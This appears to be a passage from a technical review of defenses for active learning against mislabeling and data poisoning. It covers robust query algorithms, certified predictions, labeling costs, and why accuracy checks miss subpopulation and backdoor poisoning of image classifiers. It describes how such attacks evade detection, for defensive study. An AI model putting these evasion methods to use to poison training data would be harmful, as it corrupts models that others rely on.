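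Al Forhad and Shi acknowledge that real errors may be correlated, and they ran a second test in which each digit was mistaken only for one particular other digit, such as 7 for 1. After 50 rounds, their method reached 84.9 percent accuracy, compared with 83.7 percent for ActiveLab and 70.1 percent for a project without relabeling. The test partly resembles malicious mislabeling, because all the wrong labels for a given digit name the same class. But it doesn't show what happens when the project asks a malicious labeler again, because it fixed which wrong answer a labeler gives without making him give it every time.

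This study and the one by Totakura and colleagues both concern unreliable labelers, none of whom were trying to damage the model. Their results support buying second labels when people make honest mistakes. The argument for buying them to guard against a saboteur depends on the voting arithmetic, which requires the second label to come from a different person who isn't working with the saboteur.

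## Learners that tolerate a bounded amount of corruption

Most of the defenses described so far work only if an attack leaves a visible sign, such as suspicious answers or a measurable drop in accuracy. An attacker who knows the defense can try to avoid leaving one.

The alternative is a learner whose error provably stays within a limit set by the total amount of corruption. The proof doesn't depend on who lied, why, or about which images, so it covers laziness, sabotage and collusion, including schemes nobody has thought of. The project doesn't need gold questions, a secured set or a record of who gave which label.

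### Querying only where plausible classifiers disagree

Much of this theory builds on disagreement-based active learning. The learner keeps a list of every classifier that could still be the best one, and asks for an item's label only if two classifiers on the list disagree about it. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) defines the disagreement region as the set of items on which at least two classifiers differ.

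The line of a hundred positions is again a useful example, with airplanes up to position 60 and frogs after it. Each possible classifier is a threshold, and the correct threshold is 60. If honest labelers have called an image at position 30 an airplane and one at position 80 a frog, thresholds 30 to 79 are still possible. These thresholds give different labels only at positions 31 to 79, so the learner ignores any new image outside that range.

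If 10,000 images fell at random along a continuous line of this kind, the learner would ask about only 18 of them on average, as long as every answer was correct.

If some answers may be wrong, the learner can't drop a threshold just because it contradicts a single answer. RobustCAL, a standard algorithm, drops a classifier only when it has made more mistakes than the best one on the list by a margin too large to be chance. This protects against random errors, but not against a burst of early lies.

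Suppose images arrive one at a time, spread evenly over the hundred positions, and the learner first shortens its list of thresholds after 1,000 images. A saboteur has answered "frog" for all 100 images at positions 51 to 60, and every other label is correct. Threshold 50 fits the labels perfectly, while the correct threshold, 60, disagrees with 100 of them, or 10 percent. The margin for chance is about 8 percentage points, so the learner drops threshold 60. By the same calculation, it keeps only thresholds 44 to 56.

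The saboteur then stops, and all later answers are honest. But every remaining threshold labels positions 57 to 60 as frogs, so the learner never asks about those positions again. It settles on threshold 56 and misclassifies 4 percent of images however long it runs. A passive learner that collected labels for 10,000 images would have 900 honest labels against the 100 lies and would find threshold 60.

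### Widening the margin

Chen and colleagues first make a small change to RobustCAL. A classifier $h$ stays on the list if

$$\hat L_t(h) - \hat L_t(\hat h) \le \sqrt{\frac{2\beta\hat\rho}{t}} + \frac{3\beta}{2t} + \frac{\hat\rho}{2}.$$

Here $t$ is the number of items seen, $\hat L_t(h)$ is the number of mistakes $h$ has made on queried items divided by $t$, $\hat h$ is the classifier with the fewest mistakes, and $\hat\rho$ is the share of items on which $h$ and $\hat h$ differ. $\beta$ grows slowly with the number of classifiers and the confidence required, and is about 15 in the example. The first two terms are the margin for chance, essentially as in the original rule, and the last term is new.

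The addition is proportional to $\hat\rho$ because corruption can affect the comparison only where the two classifiers differ. Each false label there counts twice, since it makes one classifier's correct answer look wrong and the other's wrong answer look right. After $t$ items, a total corruption of $C$ can therefore shift the comparison by at most $2\rho C/t$, where $\rho$ is the true share of items on which the classifiers differ. If $C$ is at most $t/8$, the shift is at most $\rho/4$. The rest of the added $\hat\rho/2$ allows for error in estimating $\rho$ from a sample.

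In the example, thresholds 50 and 60 differ on 10 percent of images, so the margin grows from 8 to 13 points and the learner keeps the correct threshold, 60. But if the saboteur kept lying for 3,000 images, the margin would shrink to 9 points and the learner would drop threshold 60.

Chen and colleagues prove that the new rule works if corruption is at most one eighth of the items seen at every point where the learner shortens its list. Their measure of corruption is strict. For each round it takes the largest change that the adversary makes to the probability of a label, over all the items that might have arrived:

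$$c_t = \max_x \left|\eta_t(x) - \eta_*(x)\right|, \qquad C = \sum_t c_t,$$

where $\eta_*(x)$ is the honest probability that item $x$ gets the label "airplane" and $\eta_t(x)$ is the probability in round $t$. The saboteur in the example is certain to lie about any image at positions 51 to 60, so every round counts as 1, even if the image that arrives is at position 5. His 100 lies add up to a corruption of 1,000. The new rule happened to withstand them at the first check, but the proof doesn't cover him.

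The condition holds with Dan, who calls every airplane a frog, if the project sends each image to one of eleven labelers at random. Dan then changes the probability of a label by at most 1/11, which is below the limit of 1/8 in every round. Two such labelers could change it by up to 2/11, which exceeds the limit.

If the condition holds, the final classifier's error exceeds the best possible error $R^*$ by at most about $\varepsilon + R^*C/n$, where $n$ is the number of items seen and $\varepsilon$ is the target accuracy, which can be made smaller with more items. A passive learner that buys every label has the same guarantee. Because $C/n$ is multiplied by $R^*$, a steady saboteur does little damage when the classes are easy to separate. This agrees with the earlier calculation for blurry images, where such a saboteur changed the prediction only for groups that were almost evenly mixed.

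The original rule can fail even when corruption stays below the limit. Chen and colleagues give an example with two classifiers that disagree about two kinds of image. The first kind is common and ambiguous, and honest labels for it split evenly. The second is clear but at most 1/64 as common, and the classifiers differ in accuracy only on this kind. An adversary lowers the share of "airplane" labels on the ambiguous images from 16 in 32 to 15 in 32, which gives the worse classifier an advantage at least four times as large as the better one's real advantage. Given enough items, the original rule drops the better classifier and can't restore it, even with more data after the adversary stops. The loss is small because the worse classifier errs only on the rare images.

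### Never dropping a classifier

An adversary can violate the one-eighth condition by corrupting a small share of the items early. If it corrupts the first 200 of 10,000 items, only 2 percent of the total are corrupted, but they can be all the learner has seen when it first shortens its list.

Chen and colleagues therefore designed a second algorithm, CALruption, which never drops a classifier. It works in stages, each four times as long as the last. At the end of a stage it estimates how much worse each classifier is than the best one, mainly from that stage's own labels, so early lies lose their influence. It then sets the probability of asking about each item $x$:

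$$q(x) = \max_{h,h'} \hat\rho(h,h') \left(\frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon_{h,h'}}\right)^2.$$

The maximum is over pairs of classifiers that disagree about $x$. Here $\epsilon$ is the precision of the coming stage, which halves from one stage to the next, and $\epsilon_{h,h'}$ is the estimated gap between the worse of the pair and the best classifier, rounded up to a power of one half. Suppose the precision is 1/32, the gap is 1/4 and the pair disagrees on 30 percent of items. The pair then gives each of those items a query probability of 0.3/64, or about 1 in 210. If the learner asks for the label, it counts the answer as about 210 answers and uses an averaging method that limits the effect of a few such heavily weighted answers.

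In the line example, the learner would still query positions 57 to 60 after the saboteur's lies, but less often. Honest answers in the next stage would make threshold 60 look better, and the learner would query those positions more often.

The learner's excess error is at most of the order of $\varepsilon + C/n$, and it uses on the order of $(R^*)^2 n + C$ labels. These bounds hold wherever the corruption falls, and the learner doesn't need to know the amount of corruption in advance. They also hold against an adversary who adapts to everything that has happened so far, as long as he chooses his strategy for each round before seeing which item arrives.

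Suppose 10,000 items arrive, corruption totals 200, and the best classifier is wrong on 5 percent of items. The table leaves out all constants and logarithms, so it gives only orders of magnitude.

| Learner | Labels | Excess error (percentage points) | Condition on corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive, labels everything | 10,000 | 0.3 | At most an eighth overall |
| RobustCAL with the wider margin | 500 | 0.3 | At most an eighth at every check |
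| CALruption | 225 | 3 | None |

Without corruption, CALruption would need about 25 labels, so the attack accounts for the other 200. The excess error is 3 points, 1 from the limited number of items and 2 from the corruption.

The simpler rule, the wider margin, has the better guarantee against a steady saboteur. Dan corrupts one label in eleven, which amounts to a corruption of 909 over 10,000 items. That adds 0.45 points to the wider margin's bound on excess error, compared with 9 points and about 900 extra labels for CALruption. CALruption is still worth using if the attack may come in bursts, especially early ones.

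The omitted constants are large. The corruption term in the theorem for CALruption is $24\,C/n$ in the worst case, which raises the 2 points to 48. The theorem also requires at least $72\beta_1/\varepsilon^2$ unlabeled items, where $\beta_1$ is above 10,000. That is more than 700,000 items even when $\varepsilon$ is 1, which allows the classifier to be wrong about everything, so the theorem does not apply to a pool of 10,000. The algorithm might still work well on such a pool, but Chen and colleagues report no experiments.

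Neither algorithm is computationally efficient. CALruption compares every pair of classifiers, which is easy for 101 thresholds (5,050 pairs) but impossible for all the possible settings of a neural network's weights. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that ideas from faster relatives of RobustCAL could help. For now, their work is more useful as evidence that a good query strategy should avoid permanently ruling anything out based on early labels than as a method a project could run.

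### Certifying single predictions

A bound on overall error may not be enough for someone who cares about one image, since an attacker can use all the corruption to get that image misclassified. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022), in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, give a separate guarantee for each prediction. The learner outputs a class and a number $\eta$, and the class is certain to be correct if the attacker has corrupted no more than a share $\eta$ of the training data. The attacker may alter items as well as labels. The basic version assumes that some classifier under consideration would make no mistakes on the uncorrupted data.

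To compute the certificate, the learner finds the lowest training error among classifiers that label the image an airplane, and the lowest among those that label it a frog. It predicts the class with the lower error. With $m$ training items, $\eta$ is the higher error minus $1/m$.

Suppose the training set has one image at each of the hundred positions, and a saboteur has relabeled the airplanes at 58, 59 and 60 as frogs. Threshold 57 fits these labels perfectly. For a new image at position 50, the best classifier that answers "frog" is threshold 49, which gets 8 training images wrong. The learner therefore answers "airplane" and certifies that answer for up to 7 percent corruption. For a new image at position 59, it answers "frog", because the best classifier that answers "airplane" gets 2 training images wrong. That answer is false, but the certificate covers only 1 percent corruption,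 so a project that thinks 3 percent is possible would know not to rely on it.

At 3 percent, the learner can't certify any image from 55 to 60, and Balcan and colleagues prove that no learner could do better without sometimes issuing a false certificate. If the true threshold were 54, the saboteur could have produced the same training labels by relabeling frogs at 55, 56 and 57 as airplanes. He would have told three lies in either case, so the learner can't tell from the data which threshold is true.

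The share of certifiable images depends on the problem. Balcan and colleagues consider classifiers that separate two classes with a flat boundary, for data spread uniformly over a ball in $d$ dimensions. They show that the certified share is at least

$$1 - \pi\sqrt{d}\,(2\eta + \varepsilon),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the sampling error. With 1 percent of the data poisoned, $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 percent and nine dimensions, this is just over 80 percent. The same formula gives 34 percent for 100 dimensions and nothing at all above about 230. Image features often have more dimensions than that, although real data are not spread uniformly and might allow more certificates than the formula suggests.

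Balcan and colleagues extend the method to active learning, with similar certificates from fewer labels. The adversary may adapt to the learner's choices and concentrate all the corruption on the items the learner queries. This is a serious threat because the learner requests so few labels.

Clean-label attacks threaten disagreement-based learners less if the honest labels contain no errors. A correct label never counts against the correct classifier, so it can't make the learner drop that classifier. Heinzler studies a learner that may decline to answer and faces any number of correctly labeled items chosen by an adversary. If the labels also contain random errors, the learner can't trust any single label, and Heinzler proves error guarantees only for threshold classifiers like the ones on the line.

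### When most raters are dishonest

Chen and colleagues' bounds become useless if most of the labels are false. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, show that a project can still succeed if its organizers judge some items themselves. In their setting, people rate the quality of items instead of assigning classes, and the goal is to find the best items. At least a share $\alpha$ of the raters are reliable. The others may collude and know exactly how the reliable raters behave. Unlike the earlier models of hostile crowds, this one assumes nothing about how the dishonest raters answer.

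Reliable raters roughly agree with one another, so they form a large group with similar ratings. If a fifth of the raters are reliable, there can be at most five separate groups of that size. The project can rate some randomly chosen items itself and pick the group that agrees with it best. Two raters seldom rate the same item, so the algorithm can't compare them directly. It fills in the missing ratings by finding a simple pattern that many raters share. It also limits how many items it counts as each rater's top items, because otherwise a spammer who gave top marks to half of the items would have more influence than an honest rater who gave top marks to a tenth.

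The project needs its own ratings if fewer than half of the raters are reliable. The dishonest raters could copy the reliable raters' behavior but shuffle the items, so that their ratings are just as consistent but favor the wrong items. Dawid and Skene's method has the same problem when most labelers invert their answers.

To find the best share $\beta$ of items, with average quality at most $\varepsilon$ below the true best on a scale from 0 to 1, the numbers of ratings needed are of the order of

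$$\frac{1}{\beta\alpha^3\varepsilon^4} \text{ per rater} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\log(1/\alpha\beta\varepsilon)}{\beta\varepsilon^2} \text{ by the project.}$$

Neither the number of ratings by the project nor the number by each rater depends on the number of items, so the project needs to rate only a negligible share of a large enough collection. But if a fifth of the raters are reliable, the project wants the best fifth of the items, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the formulas give about 2,800 ratings by the project and 6.25 million by each rater, ignoring constant factors. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the number per rater can probably be reduced.

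The proof also requires reliable raters to err independently, but the Upwork labelers didn't. The algorithm assigns items to raters at random, and Steinhardt and colleagues leave open whether choosing items based on earlier ratings, as active learning does, would reduce the work.

### Ignoring suspect labels when choosing items

Shafir and colleagues apply a similar idea to image classifiers of practical size, but without a guarantee. Their method, Noise-Aware Active Sampling, also prevents a doubtful label from ruling out further sampling in part of the data. It extends strategies that try to label at least one image in every neighborhood of similar images. Before each new selection, a filter divides the existing labels into clean and suspect ones, and the strategy ignores the suspect ones. If the only label in a neighborhood looks wrong, the neighborhood counts as unexplored and the strategy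 picks another image from it. The original image isn't relabeled, because the same labeler would probably repeat the mistake.

One filter splits the labels into three parts, trains simple models on features from a pretrained network, and flags a label if fewer than half of the models predict it. Another trains a linear classifier and flags labels that it fits poorly early in training. Both can work with a few labels per class, but filters that train a deep network on the images tend to fail with so few.

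Shafir and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and on a 50-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They replaced 20, 50 or 80 percent of the CIFAR-100 labels at random and repeated every experiment five times. At 50 percent noise, getting an average of four correct labels per class requires 800 labels. The method generally improved on ProbCover, the strategy it mainly extended, and also improved two other strategies. It still helped when a perfect filter removed the wrong training labels for both methods, so the gain came partly from choosing better items.

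Human errors were harder to handle. In a set of CIFAR-100 images labeled by people, 40.2 percent of the labels were wrong. The mistakes clustered on similar images, so returning to a suspect neighborhood could yield more wrong labels. To measure the clustering, Shafir and colleagues predicted whether each label was wrong from the 20 most similar images, and were right about 65 percent of the time. They compare this with 50 percent for evenly spread errors, but guessing that every label was correct would have scored 59.8 percent, so the clustering may be modest. A version of the method that gives suspect neighborhoods less priority did best on these images, by a small margin.

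The filter can fail. At 80 percent noise, it sometimes flagged nearly every label, and Shafir and colleagues had to return a random share of the flagged labels to the clean set. On Clothing1M, a set of about a million shop images with roughly 38 percent wrong labels, the filter's estimate of the error rate was wrong, so they entered the rate by hand. Models also did better on this set when trained on all the labels, including the suspect ones.

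None of these experiments included an attacker. In the closest test, the wrong labels were based on which classes a partly trained network confused, so errors in each class favored particular other classes. The filter should catch Dan if he labels one airplane in eleven, because its models would learn what an airplane looks like from the other ten labels. If he labeled most of the airplanes, the filter would probably flag the honest labels instead.

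## What the defenses do to the labeling budget

Active learning is meant to reduce labeling, so a defense that needs many extra labels can defeat its purpose. Lin and colleagues counted how many labels their method needed to reach a fixed accuracy, with and without an attack. When accuracy falls on the secured set, the method relabels a batch and updates the labelers' scores.

### The experiment

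The task was to tell airplanes from frogs in CIFAR-10, with 3,000 training images and 2,000 test images. The model was ResNet50, a standard 50-layer image classifier. Honest labelers made mistakes on 5 percent of images. In the mislabeling attack, one of eleven labelers was malicious. The target accuracy was 89 percent, which the classifier reached when trained on all 3,000 images with only honest mistakes in the labels.

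The baseline picked images at random and had no defenses. Without an attack, 30 runs of each method gave these labeling budgets:

| Labels needed to reach 89 percent | Random selection | Defended method |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1,186 | 572 |
| Standard deviation | 183 | 52 |
| Minimum | 608 | 462 |
| Median | 1,184 | 563 |
| Maximum | 1,536 | 672 |

The defended method needed 48 percent as many labels as random selection. The difference between the means is 614 labels, with a standard error of about 35, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The defended method's budget was also more predictable, with a standard deviation of 9 percent of the mean, compared with 15 percent for random selection.

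Under malicious mislabeling, the baseline never reached 89 percent accuracy in any of its 30 runs. Its accuracy ranged from 44 to 52 percent and was still close to 50 percent with all 3,000 labels. The defended method reached 89 percent with about a third of the training set, or roughly 1,000 labels, which is about 75 percent more than it needed without an attack. Lin and colleagues plot the baseline's accuracy under this attack but give no learning curve or spread for the defended method's result.

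The third test used clean-label poisoning, with 67 altered images. The two methods had similar test accuracy, and the defended one again needed about half as many labels. These results are weak evidence about the defense, because the attack targets a single image and should barely change test accuracy whether or not it succeeds. The reduction in labels looks like the same saving as in the first test.

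### Why the baseline collapsed

If the eleven labelers shared the work evenly, the malicious one labeled about 273 of the 3,000 images. About half of those were in the class he was attacking, so his share of false labels was

$$\frac{1}{11} \times \frac{1}{2} \approx 4.5\%,$$

or about 136 labels. The ten honest labelers, wrong on 5 percent of their 2,727 images, also made about 136 mistakes. The baseline coped with the honest mistakes on their own. It is surprising that doubling the number of wrong labels, from about 5 to 9 percent, should reduce a classifier with 89 percent accuracy to the level of a coin toss.

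Errors concentrated in one class do more harm than scattered ones, but only about 14 percent of that class would be mislabeled. A clear picture of an airplane would still resemble many others that labelers had labeled as airplanes.

Published results on similar amounts of noise show much smaller losses. *DeepShadows* (2020) trained a two-class network to separate faint galaxies from image artifacts. Flipping 10 percent of the training labels lowered its accuracy from 92.0 to 90.9 percent, and flipping a third lowered it to 88.3 percent. Flipping labels in only one class gave similar results. For comparison, retraining with other random splits of the data gave accuracies between 91.2 and 92.0 percent.

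*PENEX* (2025) includes a test that more closely resembles the attack. A tenth of the CIFAR-10 images in five of the ten classes got the label of one particular other class, which made about 5 percent of all labels wrong. An ordinary small network scored 75.9 percent with these labels, compared with 78.5 percent on clean labels.

Larger networks can memorize wrong labels, but their accuracy doesn't collapse at this noise level either. *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* reports results for an ordinary ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 with some labels flipped to a similar class. At a flip rate of 40 percent, accuracy peaked at 90.0 percent and finished at 79.9 percent. At a rate of 20 percent, it finished at 88.5 percent.

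Most of these experiments had far more than 3,000 images. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, kept accuracy on handwritten digits above 90 percent with a hundred randomly labeled examples for each correct one, but found that noisier labels require larger training sets. A small training set might explain a loss of several points, but it doesn't explain a loss of about 40 when the same baseline reached its target with 1,186 slightly noisy labels.

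A result in *Towards a New Understanding of the Training of Neural Networks* (2019) suggests another explanation. Two classes have two flip rates, here the share of airplanes labeled as frogs and the share of frogs labeled as airplanes. When these rates add up to 1, learning is impossible because a label carries no information about the true class. If the labelers shared the work evenly, the rates add up to only about 0.18.

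Suppose instead that the malicious labeler labeled every airplane in the baseline runs. All the airplanes would have the label "frog", and honest labelers would mistakenly label about 5 percent of the frogs "airplane". The flip rates would add up to 1.05, so the network would learn the classes slightly backwards. Its accuracy would be close to 50 percent and sometimes lower, as Lin and colleagues observed. Their lowest figure, 44 percent, is more than five standard errors below chance on 2,000 test images, so random guessing is unlikely to explain it.

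This is a guess, and a fault in training could also have kept accuracy near 50 percent. But a labeler who handles one image in eleven should not be able to keep it that low. By the earlier calculation for blurry images, he would have to label about 47 percent of the airplanes before a well-fitted model called clear airplanes frogs. If he did have that much influence, the experiment tested a much stronger attack than "one labeler in eleven" suggests.

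The defended method's recovery is also hard to explain. If the crowd that ruined the baseline had also labeled the defended method's first batch, the first model trained on it would have been about 50 percent accurate. Its accuracy would have had little room to fall, so an alarm would have been unlikely and the false labels would have stayed. The defended method may have started from a cleaner batch, but in that case the two methods did not face the same attack.

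### Where the saving came from

Without an attack, there were no attackers to catch, so the saving must come from how the defended method picks images, from its artificial images, or from false alarms that led it to relabel a batch and remove some honest mistakes.

Researchers usually separate such effects with an ablation, removing one part of a method at a time and repeating the test. Lin and colleagues report no ablations, so their results don't show how much selection, artificial images, relabeling and scoring each contributed.

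The artificial images could account for the whole reduction in labels. Random selection matched the accuracy of the full training set with an average of 1,186 labels, so labels beyond that point added little. Where the learning curve is this flat, a small gain in accuracy from another source can replace many labels. If each doubling of the labels adds 2 points of accuracy, and training on artificial images also adds 2 points at every number of labels, a project could reach the same 89 percent accuracy with about 593 labels, half as many, while still picking images at random. That is close to the 572 labels the defended method needed.

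Better selection could also explain it, but there is less reason to expect so much from selection alone. Lin and colleagues observe that most classic strategies for picking one item at a time do worse than random selection on deep networks. Their own strategy picks varied batches, but they leave a comparison with Coreset, an established strategy that also picks varied batches, to future work.

Uy measured the effect of selection separately, using a much simpler model. On the breast cancer data with correct labels, the advantage of margin-based selection over random selection peaked at 2.47 percentage points with 35 labels and shrank to 0.27 points with 400. The saving in labels therefore depends on the project's target.

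It also depends on what the target measures. On telescope data, Uy found that margin-based selection with 120 labels raised balanced accuracy by 1.12 points. But with false alarms limited to 1 percent of background events, the model's detection rate for real signals was 3.20 percentage points lower than that of a model trained on randomly selected items. With a 10 percent limit, it was 9.23 points lower. A project with a target for detections might conclude that active learning had wasted its labels. Lin and colleagues used only overall accuracy as their target.

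Selection can also be a defense. Miller and colleagues studied an attacker who adds items designed to look uncertain, so that an uncertainty strategy will send them for labeling. They defeated the attack with a mixed selection strategy, which picked the attacker's items less often. It didn't significantly reduce accuracy or slow learning, and it needed no labeler scores or secured set.

That result concerns altered items. Against a malicious labeler, a varied selection doesn't help much if he labels his share of whatever the strategy picks, and artificial images only copy his false labels. Of the defended method's parts, relabeling is the most likely to have protected it against mislabeling. Two further experiments would test these explanations, one using random selection with artificial images and no attack, and the other using random selection with relabeling under attack.

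### No replication so far

There seems to be no published replication of the experiment, and no newer study that measures the labeling budget of a similar defense against malicious labelers. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single dataset.

Two newer papers address related questions. In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered images so that the model would be uncertain about them but labelers would see nothing wrong. With 0.5 to 1 percent of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded up to 94 percent of the time, and the model remained useful for its ordinary task. This supports the claim that uncertainty strategies tend to select poisoned data, but it doesn't measure how a defense affects the labeling budget. *Active Learning on Adversarially Corrupted Graphs* (2026) derives the number of queries needed when an attacker tampers with a network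 of connected items instead of with labels.

The budget comparisons that used hired labelers did not include an attacker. Totakura and colleagues varied spending on the news articles from 50 to 300 units per round, and the same three methods performed best throughout. In theoretical work that does consider attacks, Balcan and colleagues show that, under their guarantees, active learning can save a substantial number of labels over passive learning only when the corrupted share is small.

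### The full cost

Lin and colleagues don't say whether the roughly 1,000 labels they needed under attack include relabels. If the figure includes them, and the method still needed 572 usable labels, about 430 labels were left for relabeling, enough for little more than 130 images. If the figure counts only first labels, and the method relabeled every batch, the total was almost 4,000 labels. Lin and colleagues also don't say whether the secured set counts towards the budget.

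A project can work out its own cost as follows:

$$\text{cost} = c\,\bigl[\,U + (h+d)R + G\,\bigr] + c_s\,S\,(1+f).$$

Here $U$ is the number of labeled images the project needs to keep. The project relabels $R$ images $h$ times each and discards a share $d$ of them. Each discarded image requires one more first label, so $d$ is added to $h$. $G$ is the number of answers to gold questions, $S$ is the size of the secured set, and $f$ is the number of times the project replaces that set. An ordinary label costs $c$ and a trusted one costs $c_s$.

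Under the unanimity rule, $h$ is 3. If honest labelers independently make mistakes on 5 percent of images, the three relabelers disagree on 14 percent, and those images are discarded. With one malicious labeler in a crowd of eleven, who mislabels only airplanes, the discarded share rises to about 25 percent. Relabeling a batch of 100 images then takes 300 relabels and about 25 replacements.

The table applies the formula to batches of 100 images. It assumes that the defended method always needs 572 usable labels, which is optimistic under attack because some false labels may remain. It also assumes a secured set of 1,000 images that the project never replaces, no gold questions, and trusted labels that cost the same as ordinary ones. Random selection also needs 1,000 test labels to measure when it has reached 89 percent.

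| Project | First labels | Extra labels for the same images | Test or secured set | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection, no attack | 1,186 | 0 | 1,000 | 2,186 |
| Defended, no attack or alarm | 572 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,572 |
| Defended, no attack, one false alarm | 586 | 300 | 1,000 | 1,886 |
| Defended, attack, two alarms | 623 | 600 | 1,000 | 2,223 |
| Defended, attack, alarm on every batch after the first | 732 | 1,896 | 1,000 | 3,628 |
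| Same selection and artificial images, three labels for every image | 572 | 1,144 | 1,000 | 2,716 |
| Random selection, three labels for every image | 1,186 | 2,372 | 1,000 | 4,558 |

Without an attack, the saving falls from 52 to 28 percent when the test labels are counted. With the 2,000 test images used in the experiment, the saving is 19 percent.

The last two rows show the cost of buying three labels for every image and using the majority answer, whether or not anyone is attacking. If the malicious labeler does one-eleventh of the work, this leaves about 2 percent of labels wrong. Random selection reached the target with 5 percent wrong, so that should be accurate enough. Relabeling only after an alarm is cheaper if the project relabels fewer than about 350 images. If nearly every batch sets off an alarm, buying three labels from the start would have been cheaper.

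Gold questions add little to the budget. Ten for each of eleven labelers come to 110 answers, plus ten for each new labeler. The price of trusted labels matters much more. If an expert's label costs five times as much as an ordinary one, the 1,000 labels in the secured set cost as much as 5,000 ordinary labels, and replacing the set once costs the same again. A project that would otherwise have tested its model on 1,000 ordinary labels then spends the equivalent of 4,000 extra labels on security, while the defended method saves it 614 labels.

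The secured set doesn't have to grow with the training set, so a project with a hundred thousand training labels can easily afford another thousand trusted ones. But for a project that hoped to need only 572 training labels, the secured set may cost several times as much as those labels.

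## Whether overall accuracy reveals an attack

The performance check assumes that sabotage lowers accuracy, which is reasonable for the attack that Lin and colleagues mainly study. If a malicious labeler makes a two-class model classify every airplane as a frog, the model is wrong on about half of the secured set, and any project would notice. Critics reply that a careful attacker makes the model misclassify only certain images, which hardly changes overall accuracy. Reject On Negative Impact, the spam filter test by Nelson and colleagues, failed for this reason when the attacker targeted a single future message.

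The two sides have different attacks in mind. *Fragile Giants* (2024) distinguishes availability attacks, which lower accuracy on all kinds of items, from targeted attacks, which cause errors on particular items and keep accuracy high on the rest to avoid detection. Subpopulation attacks fall in between, lowering accuracy on one kind of item, such as seaplanes, without affecting the others.

### How a small group disappears in the average

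If a group makes up a share $s$ of the secured set, and an attack lowers accuracy only within that group, by $\delta$, overall accuracy falls by $s\delta$. Suppose the secured set has 1,000 images in ten equal classes, and ten of the 100 airplane images show seaplanes. The model classifies nine of the ten correctly before the attack and none afterwards. Overall accuracy falls by 0.9 percentage points, and no attack on seaplanes alone could lower it by more than 1 point.

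If two models differ by chance on 6 percent of items, as in the earlier examples, a check with a 2-point threshold would raise an alarm about 8 percent of the time. As with the half-point drops in the earlier example, a larger secured set helps only if the project also lowers the threshold. The project would need about 12,000 trusted images to detect the drop reliably.

Such an attack can take only a few false labels. A project with 600 labels would have about six labeled seaplanes, so four false labels would be a majority. A single labeler out of eleven would rarely be given four of the six, but someone with several accounts might be. The false labels also barely lower a labeler's trust score, since a person who mislabels only seaplanes is 99 percent accurate.

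Jagielski and Severi (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, found that attacks of this kind are effective on a variety of datasets and models and that existing defenses have limited success. They also proved that no defense is possible under some assumptions.

### Checking classes and subgroups separately

Measuring accuracy separately for each class can reveal some of what the average hides. But each class has fewer images, so luck matters more, and there are more comparisons that could produce a false alarm. With 100 images in each of ten classes, 20 rounds involve 200 comparisons. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5 percent, a project should raise an alarm only if a new model gets at least ten fewer images right in some class.

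The tolerance is 10 points instead of 2, but it applies to the class itself. The table gives the chance of an alarm in one round.

| Effect of the attack | Overall accuracy lost | Overall check | Airplane check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model misclassifies every airplane | 9 points | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Accuracy on airplanes falls by 15 points | 1.5 points | 28% | 90% |
| Model misclassifies every seaplane | 0.9 points | 8% | 41% |
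| Model misclassifies only images with a pattern the attacker adds | 0 | 0.5% | 0.01% |

A separate check on the ten seaplanes would almost certainly catch the third attack. Suppose the project tracks 100 subgroups of ten images each and raises an alarm when a new model gets at least five fewer images right in any subgroup. Over 20 rounds, the chance of a false alarm is about 2 percent. But an attack that made the model misclassify three in ten seaplanes would usually go undetected. Detecting a 15-point fall in accuracy in any subgroup nine times out of ten would take more than 100 images per subgroup, or well over 10,000 trusted labels in total.

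Few projects can do that, so they have to choose which subgroups to check. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that subgroups of Adult, a standard benchmark dataset, differed widely in how easily an attacker could damage them. It would make sense to use trusted labels first on the subgroups that are easiest to damage and those where errors would do the most harm. One method in *Fragile Giants* defines subgroups by clustering items according to the model's internal features. A project could use similar clusters for its checks, though the attacker may group items differently.

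### Attacks that leave ordinary images alone

No choice of subgroups helps reveal the last attack in the table, which installs a backdoor. NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *backdoor poisoning attack* in its glossary as poisoning that makes a model behave as the attacker chooses when an input contains a particular pattern. The secured set contains no images with the pattern, so accuracy on it can stay the same in every class.

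In *Double-Cross Attacks*, Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher (2021) demonstrated a backdoor attack on active learning by an outsider who can submit images to the pool and query the model, but cannot access its internals or influence the labelers. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded more than 90 percent of the time without reducing accuracy on normal images, and altered images made up less than 0.1 percent of the training data. When the attacker could see only the predicted class, the average success rate was 68 percent on CIFAR-10 and 48 percent on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

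They also tried the attack on their own model in Amazon SageMaker, a commercial service that combines active learning with human labeling. All the altered images met the service's criteria for human labeling. Workers gave 98.1 percent of them the correct label, which was also the one the attacker wanted, and correctly labeled 99.1 percent of the unaltered images. As with other clean-label poison, neither scoring the workers nor relabeling the images would help.

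Zhi and colleagues studied an attacker with more knowledge, who knows the model's parameters and can alter some of the images entering the pool, but not the labels. The 94 percent success rate mentioned earlier was for images of house numbers. The highest rate on CIFAR-10 was 54 percent, and the highest on pictures of clothing was 35 percent. An attack with no effect would score about 10 percent, probably because a tenth of the test images belong to the attacker's chosen class. On CIFAR-10, the poisoned models classified 55 to 58 percent of the new, distorted images correctly, compared with 55 percent for a model trained without poison, so they would have passed a performance check.

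### Randomized and diverse selection

One response to such attacks is to make the query strategy harder to exploit. Miller and colleagues use a mixed strategy that picks some items by uncertainty and others at random or by how much they should improve the model. In a test on handwritten 5s and 6s, selecting by uncertainty alone always picked the attacker's images, and it went from the best strategy to the worst when there was an attack. Of the mixtures, the one that used uncertainty a quarter of the time did best under attack. But this attack lowered overall accuracy, so a performance check might have caught it too.

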